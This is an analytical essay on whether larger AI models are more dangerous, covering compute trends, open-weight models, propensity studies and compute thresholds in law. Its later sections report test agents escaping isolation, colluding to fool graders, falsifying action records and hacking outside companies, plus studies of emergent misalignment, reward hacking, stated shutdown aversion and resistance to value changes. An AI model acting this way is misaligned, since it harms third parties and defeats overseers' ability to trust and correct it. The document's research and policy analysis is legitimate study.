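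ln 10 / ln r years

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. The lowest comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute language models needed to predict standard collections of text equally well halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Later work at Epoch AI puts r at about 6. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, estimates 16 to 60.

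The last column of this table shows how long it would be before a single graphics chip could do the training in a year, assuming the chip performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²¹ in a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations | From 10²⁶ operations to one chip for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 9.4 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 5.8 years |
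| 16 times | 10 months | 3.7 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.5 years |

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, argues that controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The last column is much more speculative than the middle one, because nobody knows whether the trend can continue that far. A model has to store its knowledge somewhere, and Zhang and colleagues found that small models have improved much less at general knowledge than at maths.

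The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which leaves out most of the benefit of post-training. Scher used scores on tests of ability, which also reflect post-training and distillation from models that somebody else paid to train. His kind of estimate is more relevant to the spread of dangerous abilities, but it can be too high if developers train their models to do well on the tests.

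Comparing the wrong pair of models can also easily exaggerate how fast methods improve. Epoch AI gives Grok 4 (July 2025) a score of 147 and estimates its training compute at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek-V3.2, released five months later, scores 146 with 4.2 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as much. Methods surely didn't improve a hundredfold in five months. xAI probably got unusually little out of its compute, and Epoch calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative.

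A comparison with GPT-4 gives a less dramatic result but is more reliable. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scores 20 points higher, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen more than fivefold in under three years.

### What fits on a home computer

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, measured how much the number of parameters needed for a given score fell, instead of the compute. Puri collected results for over 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Each model's score was its average on six tests of reasoning, maths, knowledge and following instructions. The number of parameters needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The training compute needed may have fallen much less, because developers were also training small models for longer.

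Puri then estimated how much computing power someone would need for several kinds of online harm, including disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. For each, Puri took a real case, worked out how much text, sound or imagery a model would have to generate, and measured the computation on a graphics chip. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware.

Ordinary uses of AI that Puri measured, such as transcribing customer calls, needed more computing power than any of the campaigns. A government therefore couldn't restrict computing power enough to block the campaigns without also blocking a lot of legitimate business.

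This study provides little evidence about the newest models, because Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025 and the best model on it scored only 52%. Developers may also have tuned their models to the tests, as Puri acknowledges. The estimates of harm assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are capable enough to cause that harm, which Puri admits isn't fully proven. However, Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion study found that even some 7-billion-parameter models could change people's minds.

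Computing power was never the main obstacle to these crimes. People ran similar scams before language models existed, and a fraudster still needs ways to reach victims and collect their money. Puri's results are good evidence that limiting computing power won't stop this kind of harm, but they don't show how much more of it small models will cause.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the general ability of the best models from a year or less before. If that continues, an ability that first appears in a model run in a data centre this year may be available on a home computer next year.

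### Systems that do only one thing

A narrow system can be far smaller than a language model and still do better at its own task. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung introduced in 2025, has only 7 million parameters. She tested it on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The model produces an answer, then repeatedly feeds it back through the same network to improve it.

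The Tiny Recursive Model solved 45% of the puzzles in the first ARC-AGI set and 8% in a harder set. DeepSeek R1, which has almost 100,000 times as many parameters, solved about 16% and 1%. Large language models have since overtaken the smaller model, but its results show that a system designed for only one kind of problem may need very few parameters. It can't write an email or break into a computer, so a rule based on its puzzle scores would greatly overestimate its danger.

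A voice generator can be about as small and much more useful to a criminal. Puri cites an experiment that used fake recordings from lightweight generators, including one with fewer than 10 million parameters. People recognised the fakes only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Biological design models could contribute to much worse harm. They learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and can propose new sequences. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 0.5% of the estimate for Grok 4. Protein models such as AlphaFold 2 used far less computing power.

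Researchers have used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of these viruses worked in the laboratory. Doctors might eventually use such viruses against infections that resist antibiotics. Better versions of the same methods could also help someone design a virus that harms people, so Evo 2's developers trained it without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. Anyone who wanted to misuse a design would still need the skill and equipment to make the virus.

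The Tiny Recursive Model and Evo 2 are both small compared with a leading chatbot, but only Evo 2 raises serious safety questions. To identify which small models deserve attention, a regulator would have to examine their training data and what they can produce.

### How long the largest systems stay ahead

People who want to concentrate on the largest models can accept most of this, but they reply that the largest systems still reach each new general ability first, so testing them warns everyone else. Defenders can use the strongest models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Defenders also benefit when models get cheaper, and by the time a small model matches last year's best model, it may face defences built with this year's.

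How useful the warning is depends on how long it lasts. The best evidence compares open-weight models with the earliest closed models that performed as well. Epoch AI, the US government's testing centre CAISI (2026) and Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) measured general ability. AISI and Barry (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) measured hacking ability.

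| Measure | Open-weight model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| General ability (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |
| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
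| Hacking (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had found that open models trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025, so on its tests open models were catching up. But GLM-5.2 only matched closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figures couldn't be used to predict how soon open models would make the same jump.

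In July, Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

GLM-5.3 came closer in August, producing a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's test on flaws in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview did so in 56. On that one test, an open model had taken about four months to almost catch up with a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

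The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. Raschka points out that companies may have had private models with the same scores earlier. Open models may also do worse on unfamiliar problems than on public tests. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the security company Irregular tested whether the model could find planted flaws. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model was helped by code it had memorised.

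Open models can be very large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 1.4 terabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. The lag of a few months is the time before an ability becomes available outside its developer's control. It takes longer to reach a home computer, but someone with serious intentions could use a small cluster instead. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips may run on only a few.

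Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, predicts that the best closed models will keep reaching valuable new tasks first, leaving open models in "perpetual catch-up". It makes an exception for coding, where open models should stay close because developers have plenty of public code and can check answers automatically. Developers have the same advantages when training models to find security flaws, so hacking may be one of the areas where closed models' lead is hardest to keep.

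Defenders do gain from these models. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws it identified in 269 open-source projects. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models at finding flaws but is well behind them at building exploits. That difference favours defenders, who need to find flaws but rarely need to exploit them.

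Security fixes can also help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could study fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not reached users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A few months' warning helps a company that installs updates within days much more than it helps a hospital with old equipment that nobody can update.

### When the weaker model is riskier

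A less capable model can be more dangerous if it refuses fewer harmful requests. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

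CAISI's results were less one-sided. It found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits, but also that it blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did. The model also seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models. But good safeguards give limited protection once people can download a model and change it. Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities.

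A model's size still affects how dangerous it is. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and tested them on biology, chemistry and hacking. Dangerous capabilities increased more in the larger models. A very small model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal, even if it doesn't refuse.

A company with a closed model can add safeguards after release, ban users or withdraw the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. After publication, Z.ai could not take back the copies that people had downloaded.

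## Whether larger models are more inclined to do harm

A larger model usually has more dangerous knowledge, but having that knowledge doesn't make the model more likely to use it. To find out whether size affects how inclined a model is to do harm, researchers compare models of different sizes and count how often each one repeats falsehoods, flatters the user, cheats or expresses a harmful aim. Larger models have shown some of these faults more often and others less often. Developers can also make a model much worse, or much better, by changing its training without changing its size.

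### Falsehoods and flattery

*TruthfulQA* (2021), by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, gave an early sign that size could make a model worse. They wrote 817 questions that many people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and put them to GPT-3 and several other families of models, with up to 175 billion parameters. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The larger models in a family were usually less truthful. A model with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than one with 125 million.

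Lin and colleagues think this happens because a model that learns to predict text learns people's misconceptions as well as facts, and a larger model learns both better. The smaller models also gave vague answers more often, and these counted as truthful because they weren't false. So the result doesn't show that larger models were more inclined to deceive. The trend didn't last. OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had greatly improved GPT-4's score on these questions, and Ren and colleagues later found that more capable chat models tended to do better on them.

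In 2022 Ian McKenzie and colleagues offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, a trend called inverse scaling. In one of the eleven winning tasks, someone takes a bet with terrible odds and happens to win, and the model has to say whether taking the bet was a good decision. The prompt begins with examples in which every good decision also turned out well. Larger models were better at picking up this misleading pattern, so they more often judged the decision by its result.

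The contest's largest model had 280 billion parameters. Jason Wei and colleagues then tested Google's PaLM models on the same tasks. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as the contest's largest. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), they report that performance still fell steadily with size on only four of the eleven tasks. On six, it fell and then rose again in the largest model. A fault that grows with size over one range can therefore disappear over the next, so it would be a mistake to assume that such a trend continues in models ten times as large. Most of the tasks also measured mistakes rather than harmful tendencies.

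*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues, came closer to measuring propensity. The researchers tested Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters on thousands of questions written by a language model. In some questions, the user describes their views before asking for the model's opinion. Larger models were more likely to give the opinion the user seemed to hold, and the largest did so more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and AI research. Larger models also more often said they wanted to acquire resources or keep their current goals. Training on human ratings made models more likely to say they didn't want to be shut down.

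Flattery depends partly on ability, because a model has to work out what you think before it can agree with you. This may be why flattery grew with size. Jerry Wei and colleagues reported the same growth in PaLM models in 2023. The models agreed with users about 20 percentage points more often at 62 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and another 10 points more often at 540 billion. But a short round of extra training on simple made-up examples substantially reduced the flattery.

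Post-training can also make a model more inclined to do harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote. The company blamed several changes to the model's training, including greater use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and there is no reason to think the update made the model larger.

### Harmful tendencies in small models

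In 2025 a group that included Evans trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code and found that it became harmful in many other ways, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

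The first experiments on emergent misalignment used large models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues showed that the effect also occurs in small ones. They trained models from three families, with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports, and then asked them about unrelated subjects. The smallest model gave harmful answers about 8% of the time, and some of the larger ones did so up to 40% of the time.

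*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar rates after training on the same three subjects. Its researchers asked each model 168 questions from outside its training subject, eight times each. The model with medical training gave harmful answers 26.8% of the time, the one with financial training 34.5%, and the one with sports training 27.3%.

These experiments show that a model doesn't have to be large to have broadly harmful tendencies. The researchers produced those tendencies deliberately, so the experiments don't show that small models are as likely as large ones to develop them in ordinary use. A model with 0.5 billion parameters also can't do much with a harmful tendency beyond giving bad advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the first to point out a hopeful side to these results. If training a model to do one bad thing makes it bad in general, training it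 to do a few good things might make it good in general.

### Larger models have more consistent preferences

A model that occasionally gives a harmful answer is less worrying than one that consistently pursues a harmful goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have consistent preferences. They described 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer.

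By their definition, a model's preferences are coherent if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for every pair of outcomes, the model either prefers one or rates both equally. They are transitive if a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Coherent preferences can be described by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

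Real models sometimes answer the same question differently, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

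The formula fitted more capable models better. Their preferences also went round in circles less often. Someone who settled every comparison by tossing a coin would produce a circle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. The researchers used scores on MMLU, the exam test, to stand for scale, so strictly these are trends with ability rather than size:

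| Stated preferences | In more capable models |
|---|---|
| Fit with a utility function | Better |
| Choosing the highest-utility option in open questions | More often (over 60% in the largest models) |
| Favouring outcomes that give AI power without force | No clear change |
| Favouring outcomes that give AI power by force | Much less |
| Accepting future changes to the model's own values | Less |

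The last two rows show that more capable models expressed less preference for taking power by force, which is reassuring, but also less acceptance of changes to their values, which could make a bad value harder to correct. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Larger models may appear more coherent partly because they understand the questions better. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. A weak model that always picks the first option because it doesn't understand the question would then appear indifferent between all the options. The test also relies almost entirely on what models say they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

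### The hot mess theory

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that things behave less coherently as they become more intelligent, meaning that their behaviour looks less like the pursuit of a single goal. He supported this "hot mess" theory with a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

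The survey measured people's impressions. We may think an ant is coherent because we only see it carrying food, and think a company is incoherent because we read about its internal arguments. A large company also achieves most things better than an ant does, however many goals it has.

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the theory on models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions at least 30 times each and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes:

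error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always outputs 110 has a squared error of 100, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, but all from variance, so its incoherence is 1. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal would make errors that come from bias, like the first model's.

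The researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, on exam questions they had sorted by difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors at every level. On easy questions, larger models' errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, they were about as consistent as smaller models' errors, or less so, though this trend was noisy. The length of a model's reasoning predicted how consistent its errors were better than model size did. In every family they tested, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, errors became less consistent as the reasoning or the series of actions got longer.

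They also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point. But as size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the networks learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This is only somewhat reassuring, because incoherence measures variance as a share of total error. If making a model larger reduces squared bias from 80 to 10 and variance from 20 to 10, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, even though the larger model is both less erratic and less biased.

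A more important limitation is that all the tasks had right answers, and the researchers believe that the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors should come to dominate as models improve, because the models would get better at doing what was rewarded instead of what the developers wanted.

### Whether the two findings conflict

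Mazeika and colleagues ask whether a model's choices on many different questions are consistent with each other. Hägele and colleagues ask whether a model fails in the same way each time it answers the same question. A model can be consistent across questions but not across repeated attempts at one question. Suppose it chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 85% of the time. A utility function fits these choices almost perfectly, yet the model still chooses B over A 30% of the time.

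The tasks also differ in length. Mazeika and colleagues asked short questions that called for a single letter in reply. Hägele and colleagues also found larger models more consistent on easy tasks of this kind. Running a project for a week is much more like the long, difficult tasks that Hägele and colleagues used. A model could well express stable preferences when asked and still behave erratically during long tasks.

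Hägele and colleagues reused some of the questions that Perez and colleagues had written about AI risk. When Claude Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected in its own words, it gave a different response nearly every time. Asking such a model once whether it wants to avoid being shut down therefore tells you very little about what it would do.

Neither study found that larger models have worse aims. At most, Mazeika and colleagues showed that more capable models are more likely to have consistent preferences, whatever those preferences are. This consistency would make a model more dangerous if its preferences were harmful, and more dependable if they were harmless.

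### The Hugging Face incident

Questionnaires matter less now that developers give models long tasks to do on their own. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI invited outside investigators to study what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

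Many of these agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat and worked together to fool the program that graded them. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grading worked, and that stealing the answers was a lesser goal. Some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the others. Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale.

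Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. He also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for only about 5%. Whether the unreleased model was more inclined to join in depends on how many agents of each kind had the chance. If 5% of the agents that found the message board ran on Sol, then Sol was no less inclined than the other model. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, so we can't learn much from the incident about the effect of scale.

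The investigators had only a few days at OpenAI's offices and had to let the company remove confidential details. They also left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. But they had the messages themselves and about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning, which is far better evidence than a company's own summary.

Other companies then found similar incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that Anthropic had accidentally left its models connected to the open internet in about 141,000 test runs, and that in three of them a model broke into a real company. An unreleased model stopped when it realised that the target was real, but Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. Three cases in 141,000 is a very low rate, but most of the runs probably gave the model no reason to leave the test.

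Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* describes two more incidents, one at Meta and one at the UK AI Security Institute, where Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted a malicious update to someone's software project. The project's owner noticed the update and rejected it. In many of these cases, the developers had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the public versions would almost certainly have refused a request to hack.

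Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that OpenAI also took one of its internal models offline for months because it kept trying to break out of its test environments and get around restrictions. The company used the time to develop new safeguards and to train the model to keep its instructions in mind. OpenAI based this decision on the model's propensity rather than its capability, and a company that looked only at parameters or compute would have had no reason to take the model offline.

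The best rates for comparing models come from the UK AI Security Institute. In its tests, Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat 7.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% of the time, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI's models consistently tried to cheat more often than Anthropic's. The difference looks like an effect of how each company trains its models, but their sizes are unknown, so scale may also have contributed.

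### What changes when there are many copies

Agents that work together can do things that none of them could do alone, as METR found in the Hugging Face incident. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of making an important discovery. If the chances are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one agent makes it, and if the agents share what they learn, all of them can use it without any increase in model size.

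This also makes the hot mess theory less reassuring. An agent that behaves differently on every attempt is bad at carrying out a plan alone, but a large group of such agents tries more approaches, and a shared message board lets them keep whatever works. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work from it, directly or through others.

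Copies of a model can also influence one another's behaviour. Against Moloch, a newsletter, quotes an agent that recognised the attack as outside its task but noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part in the attack, and concluded that it should continue. Many of the 700 agents were copies of one model in nearly the same situation, and each could see that others had already joined, so we shouldn't count their actions as 700 separate decisions to do harm.

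BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano said in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there could be billions of AI systems in four years. Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human ratings and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He expects these systems to be better than the best humans at everything and to think much faster. If he is even partly right, the number of copies may matter more than the number of parameters in each.

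### Learned cheating or poor security

Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores. These models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. But the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim to take full control.

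An example with invented numbers shows how ability could change what a model learns from the same training. A model gets 1 point for passing a test and loses 1 point if the grader catches it cheating. The test is so hard that an honest attempt passes only 10% of the time and scores 0.1 points on average. The grader catches crude cheating 90% of the time, so a model that cheats crudely loses 0.8 points on average. The grader catches subtle cheating only 20% of the time, so a model that cheats subtly gains 0.6 points on average. A model that can only cheat crudely will therefore learn to be honest, while a more capable model will learn to cheat subtly. If the developer switches to a test that honest attempts pass 90% of the time, both models do best by being honest.

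If this is how it works, larger models could be more inclined to cheat even if developers train them the same way as smaller ones. But the developer's choice of tests matters at least as much as the model's ability.

The two writers in Breakthrough Journal put much more weight on the circumstances. The agents had impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a poorly secured environment, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The writers compare such tests to test flights that push a new aircraft to extremes to find out where it fails. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in models that companies have released with reasonable safeguards, and they consider people misusing AI a far more obvious risk.

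Breakthrough Journal is right that the circumstances made the attack much easier, and that a failure under extreme conditions doesn't show how often a product will fail in ordinary use. But the test's poor security, which explains how the agents got out, doesn't fully explain why they attacked an outside company, or why an agent did something it had recognised as outside its task. For that, Breakthrough Journal relies on the same explanation as Christiano, that training had rewarded cheating. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because a prototype that breaks up in a test doesn't damage somebody else's plane.

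Anthropic has tested the effect of training directly. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, called Hacker Opus, on the worst tasks they could find, including ones that rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten reports that it cheated and hacked readily, including in a copy of the situation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Without grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader easy to find.

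This is the best evidence that training causes the problem, because the researchers compared Hacker Opus with an ordinary version of the same model. It supports Breakthrough Journal's view that developers can find the fault and perhaps fix it. But it also gives Christiano reason to worry, because the bad behaviour returned whenever the model could earn a score, and companies are giving their models more work of that kind.

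### Does intelligence supply the aims?

LeCun, Zador and Pinker argued that intelligence does not give a system aims of its own. These incidents don't refute that, since both readings explain the agents' behaviour by what OpenAI rewarded rather than by intelligence alone.

The incidents do count against the further claim that a machine without evolved instincts would serve whatever goals people set for it. OpenAI wanted to find out how well its agents could hack a particular program, but the agents learned to pursue the score. Staying undetected and getting help from other agents helped them do this, as the argument about instrumental goals predicts, and they didn't need an evolved drive to dominate.

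Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* explains why models might acquire harmful aims as they become more capable. A model that has only learned to predict text mostly imitates people, so it is fairly safe if it imitates nice ones. But companies want agents that can finish long tasks, so they also train their models to succeed at programming, hacking and games. This makes the models more capable, but it may also teach them to value success, whatever it takes. Size and harmful conduct would then be correlated among the leading models, because the companies with the most computing power also do the most such training, but a smaller model trained the same way could have the same fault.

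Breakthrough Journal sees intelligence as still a tool, and holds that a bigger model with well-designed tasks and a secure place to work should be no more inclined to do harm than a small one. Christiano sees this as true in principle but hard to rely on, because developers can't yet tell whether a model has stopped cheating or only stopped getting caught. This is harder to check in more capable models.

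Christiano accepts that the harm so far has been very small. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he says the harm could become irreversible with much more powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He calls any such number a subjective opinion, and these estimates do not measure how risk grows with scale.

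Developers could test the effect of scale more directly by training models of several sizes from the same family on the same flawed tasks and counting how often each one cheats when it has the same opportunity. They would also need to check how often each one could have cheated successfully, so that they don't mistake inability for honesty. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether incidents like this one can be traced to particular training runs. Companies would have to give the investigators access to their training records, and each investigation could take weeks or months.

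## Using size as a threshold in law and industry agreements

Lawmakers have had to decide which AI models to regulate without knowing exactly how size affects danger. Several governments set a threshold for training compute and put extra duties on developers whose models exceed it. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that companies also limit their own development, using log-perplexity as one measure.

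### The thresholds in law

Under its AI Act, the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still had this figure as of 27 July 2026.

The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them.

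A developer can rebut the presumption, but to do so it has to show, from what the model can do, that the model doesn't present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so rebutting the presumption should become easier for a model of a given size as the leading models improve.

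The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It may need this power because a capable model can fall below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2 is much more capable than GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was less than half the threshold, while GPT-4's was twice the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data.

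The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. France and Germany pressed for a higher one to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, though observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months.

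In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected their models from theft, and what they found when they tried to make the models misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Evo 2 was trained with about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 22 times the biological threshold but far below the general one. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about a month before Evo 2 came out.

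States have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute figure. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to use the same revenue figure too. Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue test.

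| | Training compute | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵, rebuttable | Commission can designate models below the threshold | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| US order 14110 | Over 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | None for models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | More duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
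| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

In California the compute figure is part of the definition of a covered model, so a developer can't get its model exempted by showing that it is harmless, and the state can't cover a smaller model because it looks dangerous. A state agency must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

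### Why start with compute

Regulators can't examine every model closely, and Heim and Koessler favour compute as the first filter because developers know it early and outsiders can check it.

One Nvidia A100 chip, running at its rated speed for a week, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 chip-weeks. If a training run gets 40% of the rated speed, the developer needs about 10,000 of these chips for three months, which nobody does by accident. Pinsent Masons says the EU's lawmakers relied on this, and cites a passage in the Act about how much planning such training takes. A cloud company that rents out the chips can also check the total from its own records without seeing the training data or the model's design.

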